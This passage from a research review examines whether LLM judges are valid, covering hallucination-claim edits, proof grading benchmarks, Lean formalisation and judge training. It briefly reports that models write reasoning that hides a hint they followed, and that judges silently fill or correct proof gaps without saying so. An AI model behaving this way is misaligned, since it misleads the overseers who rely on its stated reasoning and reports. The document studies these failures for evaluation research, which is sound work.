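Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, propose a more direct test. A valid judge should keep its verdict when an edit leaves the construct alone, and change it when an edit changes the construct. In the museum example, rewriting "It opens at 10" as "Opening time is 10" should make no difference, while "It opens at 9" should turn a Pass into a Fail. If $T$ is an edit and $J(x)$ the verdict on item $x$, the two scores are

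$$S=\Pr[J(x)=J(Tx)]\ \text{for irrelevant edits},\qquad R=\Pr[J(x)\ne J(Tx)]\ \text{for relevant edits}$$

Both $S$ and $R$ are necessary, because a judge that passes everything has a perfect $S$ of 1 but an $R$ of 0, and one that changes its verdict after every edit has an $S$ of 0 and an $R$ of 1.

The construct in their experiment was whether a scientific claim goes further than its evidence, which is close to hallucination. The irrelevant edits changed formatting, register or word order. The relevant ones made a claim broader (from one river basin to all basins, for instance) or more certain (by deleting "may"). Three people labelled all 478 edited pairs without knowing which sentence had been edited, and Chen, Chen and colleagues kept only the edits that most of the labellers found had the intended effect. Seven judge models then graded the claims. The researchers converted the grades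 into verdicts, using cut-offs that kept each judge's verdict the same on at least 90% of irrelevant edits.

On average, $S$ was 0.945 and $R$ was 0.319, so the judges missed about two thirds of the changes that mattered. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest $R$, at 0.561, and Llama 4 Scout had the lowest, at 0.093. All seven judges detected broader claims more often than more certain ones, with averages of 0.383 and 0.262.

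The experiment tested a single construct, using small or cheap models that hadn't been tuned. Some of the missed changes may also reflect a coarse grading scale, because a judge can detect a small change and still give the same grade. The result is good evidence that a steady judge can be insensitive, but it doesn't show how sensitive a strong, tuned hallucination judge would be.

Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026), at the research organisation RAND, had already tested something similar to the second condition in *Judge Reliability Harness*, although Chen, Chen and colleagues write that, as far as they know, no one had measured it for judges before. The RAND team rewrote responses so that the correct verdict flipped, and also made edits that should not change the verdict. In one test they added violations to 16 records of AI agents at work. Three judges each gave the right verdict on 14 of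 the altered records, and Claude Opus 4.5 did so on 11. These scores are much better than 0.319, but the samples are tiny and the violations were probably easier to notice than a missing "may".

Chen, Chen and colleagues also asked why ordinary agreement scores don't reveal insensitive judges. They trained simple models to predict which of two answers was labelled as better, using surface features such as length, punctuation and fragments of words. On four public sets, these models were right 55% to 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The highest figure, 67.4%, was for human votes in MT-Bench, a widely used set of chatbot comparisons. RewardBench, another of the four, was designed to prevent a preference for long answers by ensuring that the better answers weren't longer overall. As a result, choosing the shorter answer is right on 59.7% of its pairs.

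So part of a judge's agreement with such labels may come from surface features. Surface features can't explain all of it, since good judges match the MT-Bench votes on well over 67% of pairs. Length may also be part of what the votes measure, if people really do prefer longer answers.

### Reliable judges and changing rankings

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026), the largest comparison of judges so far, also found that a judge can be reliable without being valid. It collected about 541,000 judgements from 21 models on three benchmarks. One model, Qwen 3 8B, scored 0.992 for agreeing with itself on repeated runs, but it was repeating the same error. When the same pairs appeared in both orders, the share of wins it gave to the first position was 19 points away from one half.

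Norman and colleagues also found that a judge's rank depended heavily on the benchmark. They put the largest shift at 14 places, though their table implies 15 for Llama 3.3 70B. It ranked fifth on MT-Bench, which records human preferences, and 20th on JudgeBench, which has objectively right answers. This is partly because the judges scored so similarly on MT-Bench, with kappa between 0.376 and 0.511, that small differences moved a judge many places. Kappa varied much more on JudgeBench, from 0.271 to 0.875, so Llama's low rank there reflects a real weakness on that benchmark, which its MT-Bench rank didn't reveal. The models had their built-in reasoning switched off, which may have hurt some of them on the harder items.

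On MT-Bench, raw agreement exceeded kappa by 34 to 41 points. Norman and colleagues attribute this gap to chance agreement of about one third. At that rate, 85% raw agreement would give a kappa of 0.78, but the judges with about 85% had kappas near 0.49. Much of the gap probably comes from ties, which they left out of the raw figure but seem to have included in kappa.

### Is there any other practical test?

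A developer could accept all this and still argue that agreement with people is the only practical test, because nobody can look up the true toxicity of a reply. Many researchers validate judges this way. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) compared three LLM judges with five experts and found kappas of 0.77, 0.82 and 0.84, within the range of the experts' agreement with one another. It took this as support for using the judges at scale.

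Attempts to evaluate judges without labels support the reply. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, tested KR-20, a reliability statistic for checklists that requires no labels. Claude Haiku 4.5 marked short science answers against ten-point checklists and got about 5% of its verdicts wrong. KR-20 was 0.522 for these verdicts and 0.523 for verdicts with no errors, so it didn't detect the errors. Comparison with correct labels showed that the judge accepted 10.4% of the points missing from an answer and rejected only 0.1% of those present. Zhu concludes that answering any question about the judge itself requires either correct labels or varied wordings of its instructions.

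Matching the level of human agreement can still be a low bar. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, used a set of technical answers on which people agreed with one another only at a kappa of 0.562. The best judge reached 0.620. That judge is as good as another annotator, but the annotators may not have been measuring the same thing. Agreement figures also don't show where the errors are. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) points out that a judge can match human scores overall even if the items that are hard for it differ from those that are hard for people.

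The reply is right that validation has to rest on human judgement. The test by Chen, Chen and colleagues does too, since human annotators decided which edits should change the verdict. It measures agreement with people on items chosen to isolate the construct. A developer can do the same by labelling pairs of outputs that differ in one relevant detail and adding them to the test set.

HaluBench already does this in part, because four of its sources contain subtly altered answers. Those sources supplied 88 of the BlackRock test items, of which the untuned judge got 69 right and the MIPROv2 judge got 76. The gain is small, and more than half of it comes from DROP, but it is better evidence of validity than any gain on HaluEval would be.

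### When conditions change

The BlackRock training and test items had the same mix of sources, so the test shows how a tuned judge does when that mix doesn't change. Sarmah and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o saw PubMedQA and CovidQA, which are public, during its own training. If so, its agreement on those sources may overstate how well it would do on new documents. The light tuning helped on HaluEval but did harm on RAGTruth, so gains may not carry over to different data.

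Developers also replace the judge model, sometimes because a provider withdraws the old one. Yang and colleagues changed the judge while keeping the items and prompt fixed. Moving from the smallest to the largest of four Qwen3 models raised accuracy from 0.463 to 0.678 on LLMBar, a set of deliberately misleading comparisons. On PandaLM, a broader set, accuracy went from 0.779 to 0.769. No judge was best on all four datasets. Developers who upgrade a judge therefore can't assume that its agreement will improve, or that a change in reported scores comes from a change in the outputs.

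### Where the new targets differ

For reasoning, the weakest assumption is that the judge can perform the check, and data made from proofs can also contain shortcuts. For toxicity, the weakest assumption is that each item has one right label, because raters disagree about what is toxic. The assumption that outputs can be judged one at a time may fail for social bias, because unequal treatment of groups may appear only when a developer compares many replies. All three depend on the assumption of stable conditions when a developer uses the verdicts to report rates over time.

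## Reasoning: what counts as correct and whether a judge can check it

A judge of reasoning might check whether the final answer is right, whether each step is valid, whether the steps add up to a complete proof, or whether the written reasoning reflects how the model reached its answer. An output can pass one of these checks and fail another.

Take the problem of finding the smallest value of $x+4/x$ for positive $x$, with this invented solution:

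1. Both terms are positive.
2. The sum of two positive terms is smallest when the terms are equal.
3. The terms are equal when $x=4/x$, which gives $x=2$.
4. The smallest value is therefore $2+2=4$.

The answer is right, but step 2 is false as a general rule. The terms of $x+4/x^2$ are equal near $x=1.59$, where the sum is 3.17, but the sum is smaller at $x=2$, where it is 3. The rule works for $x+4/x$ because the product of the two terms is always 4, but the solution leaves this out. A sound argument is that $x+4/x-4=(x-2)^2/x$, which is never negative and is zero at $x=2$.

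A proof can also be incomplete even if every step is correct. A solution that showed only that $x+4/x\ge 4$ would not show whether the sum ever reaches 4. A model might also reproduce an answer from its training data and write steps to fit it, in which case even a perfect proof would poorly describe how the model reached the answer.

Right answers often come with bad reasoning. For *Right Is Not Enough* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), mathematics graduate students checked solutions to 146 competition problems by two early reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B. The answer was right for 80.1% of the problems, but the reasoning was sound for only 39.7%. Of the 31 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, the models answered 13 correctly, none with sound reasoning. Newer models would probably do better. Still, a judge trained on final-answer labels would learn to accept all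 117 right answers, including the 59 with unsound reasoning.

### What the text can reveal

A judge that sees only the text can in principle assess the answer, the steps and the completeness of the proof, because these depend only on the problem, the solution and mathematics. But the text may not show how the model reached its answer. In one example from *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026), a small Llama model answered E to a multiple-choice problem. When the researchers added a hint pointing to B, the model wrote a coherent derivation of B without mentioning the hint.

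Angdembay and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini rate 1,303 pieces of reasoning that people had labelled as faithful or unfaithful to the model's real process. Its AUROC was 0.782, against 0.703 for a baseline that used only whether the answer was wrong, so the text contains some clues to faithfulness. It did better on right answers (0.830) than on wrong ones (0.679), where most of the unfaithful reasoning was. The labels are also uncertain, since *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) points out that no gold-standard measure exists without ground truth about the model's underlying reasoning. Researchers can instead examine the model's internal activity. In *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026), a classifier trained on that activity did 28.4% better than an LLM judge.

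### Why a proof is harder to check than a summary

The weak point for reasoning is the judge's ability to check a proof, because there is no document to compare it with. To reject step 2 above, the judge has to know that the rule is false or find a counterexample, and to notice a missing case, it has to work out what the cases are. That may take nearly as much skill as writing the proof.

On the other hand, following a proof is usually easier than finding one, because the writer has already chosen the approach. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi et al., 2026) tested six models on Olympiad-level proofs that people had graded. Balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B, a small open model, to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The gap is modest for models that differ greatly in their ability to solve such problems.

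The small models fell behind mainly because they accepted more flawed proofs. Sometimes a judge repeated the faulty argument and approved it, and sometimes it supplied a missing justification itself without reporting the gap. Naik and colleagues found both failures in all the models.

A judge can also get better by working through the problem before it answers. Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, had small Qwen 3 models pick the better of two answers from RewardBench, with and without their built-in reasoning. These are the results for the largest, which has 4 billion parameters:

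| Help given to the judge | Accuracy on reasoning items (%) | Accuracy on safety items (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.1 | 84.2 |
| Seven labelled examples | 79.2 | 91.7 |
| Written rubric | 78.5 | 95.3 |
| Reference answer from a stronger model | 85.7 | 90.0 |
| Built-in reasoning | 96.1 | 87.7 |

Examples and rubrics, which a prompt optimiser can add, helped a lot with safety but hardly at all with reasoning. This is probably because a prompt can state the policy that the safety judge was missing but can't supply the calculation that the reasoning judge was missing. The experiment used very small models, so the pattern may be weaker in large ones.

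### Reference solutions and marking schemes

A developer can turn the check back into a comparison by giving the judge a correct solution and a marking scheme. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) includes a marking scheme for a polynomial problem from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO). The scheme gives one point for reducing the problem to a simpler case and two points for each of three later steps, for a total of seven. A solution that stops after the first of those three steps can get at most three points. The judge only has to find and check each part of the solution, because the scheme already lists what a proof needs.

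Ma and colleagues collected 435 model-written solutions to 145 competition problems, had experts grade them from 0 to 7, and then had six models grade them with different amounts of help. The table gives the mean absolute error in points.

| Judge | No help | Reference solution | Marking scheme | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1.68 | 1.33 | 1.07 | 0.96 |
| GPT-5 | 1.71 | 1.40 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
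| o4-mini | 1.91 | 1.50 | 1.23 | 1.37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.11 | 1.91 | 1.14 | 1.34 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.84 | 2.74 | 1.30 | 1.36 |
| GPT-4o | 3.00 | 2.37 | 1.83 | 2.20 |

The marking scheme helped every model more than the reference solution did. GPT-4o, the judge in the BlackRock experiment, was off by three points out of seven without help.

Some of this gain comes from matching how the experts distribute points rather than from better mathematical judgment, because the experts graded with the same marking schemes that the judge sees. Two graders can agree that a proof has a gap and still disagree about whether to deduct one point or three.

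Comparing a proof with a reference also fails when the proof is valid but takes a different route. The grading prompt in *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025) therefore calls the grading scheme "advisory guidance, not a script". To grade such a proof, the judge has to check the mathematics directly.

### Trojan-Bench: grading with and without help

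Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, built Trojan-Bench by inserting errors into correct solutions to the six USAMO 2025 problems. The errors were meant to cost a chosen number of points. About a third were logical gaps, and others included misapplied theorems and calculation mistakes. Two experts graded the resulting 48 solutions from 0 to 7. In the "full" setting, the LLM judge gets the reference solution and marking scheme. In the "blind" setting, it gets only the problem and the solution to grade.

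The two experts' agreement, measured by quadratic weighted kappa, was 0.76. This version of kappa penalizes disagreements by the square of the distance between two grades, so a two-point disagreement counts four times as much as a one-point disagreement.

Ospanov and colleagues ran 16 models, four of them with reasoning both on and off, and count these as 20 models. The table shows the 13 versions with complete results in both settings. Each judge graded every solution 16 times, and the kappas are for the average grade. Leniency is the judge's average grade minus the experts', so a positive number means the judge was too generous.

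| Judge | Kappa, full | Kappa, blind | Leniency, full | Leniency, blind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, reasoning | 0.69 | 0.42 | −0.67 | −1.46 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.68 | 0.43 | +0.44 | −0.25 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning | 0.65 | 0.52 | +0.23 | −0.85 |
| GPT-5 | 0.59 | 0.48 | +0.98 | −0.63 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, reasoning | 0.55 | 0.40 | +1.17 | −0.21 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.49 | 0.39 | +1.33 | +1.56 |
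| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.46 | 0.35 | +1.31 | −0.40 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.43 | 0.53 | +1.50 | −0.08 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.32 | 0.48 | +1.83 | −0.10 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.31 | 0.43 | +1.92 | −0.92 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.29 | 0.06 | +2.08 | −2.83 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.08 | 0.28 | +2.92 | +1.04 |
| GPT-4o | 0.06 | 0.03 | +3.06 | +0.81 |

DeepSeek-V4-Flash without reasoning also did badly in both settings, with average kappas of 0.23 and 0.07 for single grades. The other models (DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro in two modes, Qwen3.5-9B and two Prometheus models) ran only in the full setting, and none reached 0.60.

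The best kappas were 0.69 with full help and 0.53 blind, both below the experts' 0.76. The real gap is probably larger. With quadratic weights, the kappa between two sets of grades $a$ and $b$ is

$$\kappa=1-\frac{\text{mean of }(a-b)^2}{\mathrm{Var}(a)+\mathrm{Var}(b)+(\bar a-\bar b)^2}$$

The root-mean-square difference between the experts' grades was 1.09 points, and neither expert was noticeably stricter. The models' results imply that the expert grades had a standard deviation of about 2.3 points. These figures give a kappa of about 0.89 for the experts, which matches their reported correlation. The published kappa of 0.76 may be an average of separate kappas for each problem.

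A blind judge doesn't know how many points the marking scheme takes off for each error, so it could find every mistake and still get the grades wrong. A blind kappa of 0.53 therefore understates how well the judge finds errors.

Four judges (GPT-5 mini, Qwen3.5-27B, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3-8B) did better without the marking scheme. With it they graded far too generously, and Ospanov and colleagues suggest that weaker judges tend to award most of the points on each line. The test may add to this because its flawed solutions are edited copies of correct ones and look right in a loose comparison. A marking scheme helps only if the judge can tell whether a step meets the scheme's requirements or just looks as if it does.

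### How MABGrader chooses a grade

Ospanov and colleagues also propose a grading method called MABGrader. It treats the eight possible grades as arms of a "multi-armed bandit", a standard problem in which a gambler has to find the best of several slot machines without wasting too many plays. For each grade, the model writes a justification. The same model then rates how fair that grade is from 1 to 5, and MABGrader converts the rating to a reward between 0 and 1. After trying every grade once, it next examines the grade with the highest value of

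$$\hat\mu_g+c\sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{N_g}}$$

Here $\hat\mu_g$ is the average reward for grade $g$ so far, $N_g$ is the number of times the method has examined that grade, $t$ is the current round, and $c$ controls how much the method explores. Ospanov and colleagues used $c=0.25$ and 16 rounds.

Suppose that after ten rounds, grade 5 has an average reward of 0.75 from three trials and grade 4 has 0.5 from one. Their values are 1.07 and 1.05, so grade 5 gets the next trial. If its average stays at 0.75, its value drops to 1.03 while grade 4's rises to 1.06, so grade 4 gets the following trial. Promising grades get most of the trials, but a grade with few trials can still be tried again.

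Compared with a majority vote using the prompt by Ma and colleagues, MABGrader raised kappa in the full setting from 0.46 to 0.63 for Gemini 3 Pro, from 0.41 to 0.57 for Qwen3.5-27B, and from 0.27 to 0.35 for Kimi K2.5. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the strongest of the four, kappa stayed at 0.66, below the 0.69 that model reached by averaging 16 grades. MABGrader can't run blind because both the justifications and the ratings refer to the reference solution.

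### Newer models without a reference

Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AdvancedMathBench*, tested more recent models on a simpler question, whether a proof is valid, so the judges didn't have to guess at points. Experts with PhD-level training labelled 888 model-written proofs at undergraduate and doctoral level and located the errors. The judges saw only the problem and the proof. Another model compared their explanations with the experts' notes, and it agreed with human assessments 96.7% of the time. These are the results for six of the eleven judges:

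| Judge | Valid proofs accepted (%) | Invalid proofs rejected (%) | Invalid proofs rejected for sound reasons (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest effort | 78.9 | 73.3 | 55.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1 | 70.6 | 55.8 |
| GLM-5.2 | 82.5 | 66.9 | 51.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 80.8 | 63.1 | 50.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0 | 49.0 | 39.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4 | 37.9 | 35.0 |

When GPT-5.5 correctly rejected a proof, its explanation was wrong or inadequate about a quarter of the time. A metric based only on the verdict would miss these errors. The proofs were harder than average because Kong and colleagues preferred ones on which a smaller model had given inconsistent verdicts.

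Kong and colleagues' results are mixed on whether judging a proof takes as much skill as writing one. On 31 doctoral-level problems, they compared how well each model wrote proofs with how well it judged them. Proving skill had a rank correlation of 0.78 with rejecting invalid proofs, −0.49 with accepting valid ones, and 0.21 with the overall judging score. Better provers catch more errors, but they are also stricter, which by itself leads to more rejections. GPT-5.5 rejected 95 valid proofs, 94 of them because it was too strict, for example in demanding steps that mathematicians conventionally leave out.

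On other material, models make the opposite error. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), models checking proofs in a semi-formal notation invented errors much more often than they missed them. DeepSeek-V3 found fault with all 247 correct proofs. Gemini 3.1 accepted no faulty proofs in that test, though Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted half of those in the test by Kong and colleagues. An error rate measured on one kind of proof is therefore a poor guide to the error rate on another.

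Whether a proof counts as complete can also depend on convention. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) used 21 research-level proofs, 11 valid and 10 invalid. Judges based on GPT-5.4 missed the flaws in the invalid proofs. A stricter system that checked each step found the flaw in all 10, but it also rejected 3 of the valid proofs. In one case it applied the literal definition of a type of matrix, while the human expert had assumed an extra condition that usually holds in practice. The system's objection was mathematically correct, so the disagreement was about how much a proof may leave unstated.

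### Where formal checking replaces the judge

If a proof is written in a formal language such as Lean, a small trusted program can check every step, so no language model is needed to judge whether the proof is valid. Formalising a proof can also reveal errors that people have missed. While formalising a published proof, the *GenLimitLib* (2026) project found a counterexample to one of the proof's intermediate claims and repaired the proof without changing the theorem. Formal checking works for mathematics and some software, but few legal or medical arguments could be written in a formal language.

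Lean checks the proof of whatever statement it receives, but someone still has to decide whether that statement matches the intended one. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives three Lean versions of the theorem that a continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. One is faithful, one is false because it allows the empty set, and one is trivially true and unrelated to the theorem. In a pilot study on graduate-level analysis, 19% of machine-written formal statements changed the meaning in some way.

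*Beyond Gold Standards* (Zhang, Valentino and colleagues, 2025) reports an error in a widely used dataset that resembles the incomplete proof about $x+4/x$. A competition problem asks for a proof that the minimum of an expression is 12. The formal version states only that the expression is at least 12, so a proof checker would accept a proof that never shows the expression reaches 12.

Translation is especially risky when the aim is to find mistakes, because it can remove them. *LeanSide* (2026) translates students' proof steps into Lean. Experts judged that it treated 18 of 1,038 correct steps (2%) unfaithfully, but 22 of 117 incorrect ones (19%). In 12 cases, a small slip such as a missing matrix transpose stopped the Lean code from compiling, so the system fixed the slip. *FaithformBench* (2026) calls this "silent correction". Judges in the study by Naik and colleagues did something similar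 when they filled a gap in a proof without reporting it.

So a formal system may still need a judge. *FaithSieve* (2026) uses a language model to check whether each Lean statement has the same mathematical objects and the same direction of implication as the original step, and whether it is an empty placeholder. The judge is again comparing two texts, but the comparison is technical and even people often disagree on it. Zhang and colleagues had two people rank three formal versions of each of 100 statements, and they agreed on only about 70% of pairs. GPT-5.4 matched their choices on 60% to 75% of pairs when it assessed details such as quantifiers and constants separately, but on only 59% to 63% when it gave one overall score. The rankings may have reflected style as well as meaning, so people might agree more often if asked only whether two statements mean the same thing.

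## What tuning changes in a judge of reasoning

After tuning, a judge may agree better with expert graders because it finds more errors, or only because it has learned how strict the graders are. For example, a judge might detect every skipped step but never fail a proof for one. If the graders do fail such proofs, adding one line to the prompt telling the judge to do the same would raise agreement sharply, but the judge would not detect any more errors than before.

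In *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues trained a judge of proofs and tried to work out which of the two had happened. Their training labels came from *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), for which Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues had 13 experts with Olympiad experience mark about 5,000 model-written proofs as correct or incorrect.

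### Three prompts and a training run

Mahdavi and colleagues first gave an open model, Qwen3-30B, three handwritten prompts. Under "General Summary", the model has to check each step. Under "OPC", from the Open Proof Corpus, a proof is correct if it would earn at least five points out of seven. Under "GIMO", from a system for solving Olympiad problems with Google's Gemini, a proof passes only if every step is rigorously justified. They then trained the model by reinforcement learning on the corpus, rewarding each verdict that matched the label.

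They tested the judges on 204 competition proofs, few of them correct, that humans had carefully labeled. They also used solutions to 19 hard problems with whole-number answers, and half of these solutions reached the right answer. For this second set, precision is the share of accepted solutions with the right final answer, so guessing gives 50%. Each verdict is the majority of five judgments.

| Judge | Precision, proofs (%) | Recall, proofs (%) | F1, proofs (%) | Precision, final answers (%) | Recall, final answers (%) |
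|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General Summary | 18.28 | 99.89 | 30.91 | 58.21 | 74.86 |
| OPC | 22.88 | 99.96 | 37.23 | 60.41 | 67.43 |
| GIMO | 57.58 | 87.06 | 69.28 | 64.85 | 15.53 |
| OPC, trained | 54.03 | 94.57 | 68.75 | 62.59 | 17.18 |
| GIMO, trained | 49.66 | 95.81 | 65.40 | 66.29 | 22.65 |

For every 100 correct proofs in the test set, the OPC judge accepted about 337 flawed ones before training and about 80 after it. After training, it also accepted about five fewer of the correct ones. A stricter prompt did about as much as this training on thousands of labels. The untrained GIMO judge, which used such a prompt, accepted only 64 flawed proofs by the same measure and had a slightly higher F1 than the trained OPC judge.

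Training also made the judge stricter with the lenient OPC prompt and more lenient with the strict GIMO prompt, until both had a precision of about 50% and a recall of about 95%. We would expect this if the judge was learning the graders' standard.

On final answers, the OPC judge's precision rose by about two points, less than the variation between repeated runs, and its recall fell by 50 points. Mahdavi and colleagues hypothesize that training mainly calibrates the judge, so that it learns to reject proofs with faults of style, such as missing justifications, but gets no better at checking the mathematics.

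### Separating strictness from skill

Signal detection theory, a standard tool in psychology, offers a way to test the hypothesis. Let $H$ be the share of correct solutions that a judge accepts and $F$ the share of incorrect ones it accepts. Its sensitivity is

$$d'=z(H)-z(F),\qquad F=H\cdot\frac{1-P}{P}\cdot\frac{b}{1-b}$$

where $z$ converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve, $P$ is precision and $b$ is the share of solutions that are correct. A judge that only becomes stricter lowers $H$ and $F$ together, and $d'$ stays roughly the same. A judge that guesses has a $d'$ of 0. The method assumes that the judge's impressions of correct and incorrect solutions follow normal curves of equal spread, so small differences mean little.

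For final answers, $b$ is one half. Training made the OPC judge much stricter but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Its $H$ fell from 67% to 17% and its $F$ from 44% to 10%, so $d'$ fell from 0.60 to 0.32.

A third test set, of 429 competition proofs, gives a different result. Experts graded the proofs from 0 to 7, with 6 or more counting as correct. About 22% are correct, judging by the accuracies that Mahdavi and colleagues report for another model. Training raised the OPC judge's $d'$ from 1.61 to 1.92, compared with 1.79 for the untrained GIMO judge. The trained judge's F1 was 69.68, against GIMO's 64.25. The two had similar precision, but the trained judge accepted 66% of the correct proofs and GIMO only 56%. Strictness alone can't easily explain that difference, so calibration probably accounts for most but not all of training's effect.

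The final-answer test may also be unfair to the trained judge, because it counts a solution as correct whenever the answer is right, even if the reasoning is bad. Guo and colleagues found unsound reasoning behind about half of the right answers they checked, and a good judge would reject those solutions. In one variant, Mahdavi and colleagues gave the trained judge the expected answer. Of the solutions it accepted, 99% had the right answer, but it rejected 79% of all solutions with the right answer. It must have rejected these for something other than the answer, but the test doesn't show whether the judge found real gaps in reasoning or harmless omissions.

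The 19 problems may also have been too hard for a model of this size to check, whatever it learned. After training, the judge's average response to these solutions fell from 8,609 tokens to 6,070, which counts against the idea that it checked them more deeply.

In other experiments, strictness changed a lot without any gain in skill. When Ospanov and colleagues fine-tuned a 27-billion-parameter grader and withheld the reference solutions, its average grade went from 3.40 points too low to 0.21 too high, while kappa stayed near zero. Strictness can also be changed without training. Grayzel (2026), in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, combined the verdicts of three cheap models and got the highest precision by requiring all three to pass a proof, and the highest recall by taking a majority vote.

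Setting the right level of strictness is still useful, and the right prompt depends on the model. On the 429 proofs, GIMO beat OPC with Qwen3-30B, but with GPT-OSS-120B, a larger open model, GIMO's F1 was 41 and OPC's was 76. A prompt optimiser could find the right prompt for each new model with little effort.

### Shortcuts in the labels

Like HaluEval's labels, labels for proofs can be partly predictable from irrelevant features. Mahdavi and colleagues trained a small classifier on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's content. On the corpus's 292 test proofs, it matched 75.34% of the labels, about five points more than Claude Sonnet 4, even though it doesn't work through the argument.

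They also wrote a rule with no learning. It answers "incorrect" if the word "triangle" appears. Otherwise, it answers "correct" if there is a row of three hyphens and "incorrect" if there isn't. The rule matched 65.07% of the labels, more than GPT-4.1 or the small model Qwen3-8B. It works because models often get geometry wrong, and because OpenAI's reasoning models, which wrote more of the correct proofs, use hyphens to separate sections.

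The second result may be weaker than it looks. Mahdavi and colleagues list a baseline of 53.2%, but Dekoninck and colleagues report that only 36% of the test proofs are correct. If so, always answering "incorrect" would score 64%, and the rule would beat that by just one point, though the classifier would still beat it by eleven.

An optimiser could find such cues without anyone intending it. Suppose a labelled set has 50 geometry proofs, of which 10 are correct, and 50 other proofs, of which 30 are correct. A judge that fails all the geometry proofs and passes everything else matches 70 of the 100 labels. An optimiser that rewrites instructions based on the judge's errors might add "be especially suspicious of geometric arguments". One that adds solved examples might fill the prompt with incorrect geometry proofs. Either change could raise agreement on both the training set and a held-out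 test set, because random splitting leaves the same pattern in both.

A balanced test set removes the advantage. If half the geometry proofs and half the others are correct, the same judge scores 50%. Mahdavi and colleagues built their final-answer set this way, with equal numbers of right and wrong solutions to each problem, so that knowing the problem or the model that wrote the solution doesn't help. Balancing can't remove cues that vary between solutions to the same problem. For example, if a model writes longer solutions when it fails to solve a problem, a judge may still be able to use length to identify the wrong ones.

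The 204 competition proofs aren't balanced, and Gemini wrote most of the correct ones. Some of the trained judge's gain on them could therefore come from recognising Gemini's style.

The judge trained on the corpus itself also improved mostly on proofs like those in its training data. Dekoninck and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 1,733 of the proofs, nearly all from high-school competitions. Its accuracy on similar proofs rose from 70.7% to 83.8%. On 560 undergraduate proofs, it rose only from 72.1% to 75.0%, with a margin of error of about 3.6 points on each figure.

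### Errors in the labels

Two experts graded about a tenth of the corpus independently and agreed on 90.4% of those proofs. Mahdavi and colleagues treat this figure as the accuracy of a human grader, and conclude that the test set leaves strong judges little room to improve. But it measures agreement between two graders, both of whom can be wrong. If each errs independently with probability $p$, then

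$$0.904=(1-p)^2+p^2$$

which gives a $p$ of about 5%, as Dekoninck and colleagues calculate. A perfect judge would therefore match about 95% of the labels.

GPT-5's majority vote matched the graders on 90.8% of the proofs. If its errors were independent of the graders' errors, it was wrong on about 5% of the proofs, and about half of its disagreements with the graders were the graders' mistakes. GPT-OSS-120B matched the graders on 87.67%, which under the same assumption means it was wrong on about 8%. A better judge would score only a few points higher on this test, and with 292 proofs the margin of error is more than three points.

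The true error rate in the labels is probably higher than 5%. Most disagreements arose because one grader had overlooked a mistake in the proof, and a subtle mistake that both graders overlook produces no disagreement.

### Training that improves error detection

Better labels can produce a better judge. In *LeanPRM*, Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026) used the proof checker Lean to label individual proof steps. Claude models wrote each proof in ordinary language and paired every step with a line of Lean code, without seeing whether the code worked. Lean then checked the lines in order. Steps before the first failure were labelled correct, and the failing step and all later ones were labelled incorrect. A second model removed cases in which only the Lean code was at fault. This produced 152,000 labelled steps from 10,634 proofs, with no human annotation.

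They then trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on these labels and compared it with copies trained instead on human step labels or on solving problems. The trained judges read only the ordinary-language proof.

| Training | Held-out proofs, all steps labelled correctly (%) | PRMBench, first error found (%) | IMO-GradingBench, balanced accuracy (%) | ProcessBench, F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.2 | 42.5 | 53.8 | 74.3 |
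| Solving problems | 48.3 | 41.5 | 52.4 | 71.2 |
| Human step labels | 60.3 | 43.3 | 57.0 | 83.0 |
| Lean step labels | 74.7 | 47.4 | 66.4 | 74.9 |

The first two columns are the best evidence that the judge improved, because a judge that only became stricter would often flag the wrong step. The judge located more first errors both in the held-out proofs, which come from the same source as the training data, and in PRMBench, which doesn't. Learning to solve problems raised the model's own success rate from 30.0% to 47.5% but didn't help it judge at all.

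The gain was modest in practice. When the Lean-trained judge chose one of 16 attempts at an Olympiad problem, its choice was correct 35.9% of the time, compared with 32.4% for a random choice.

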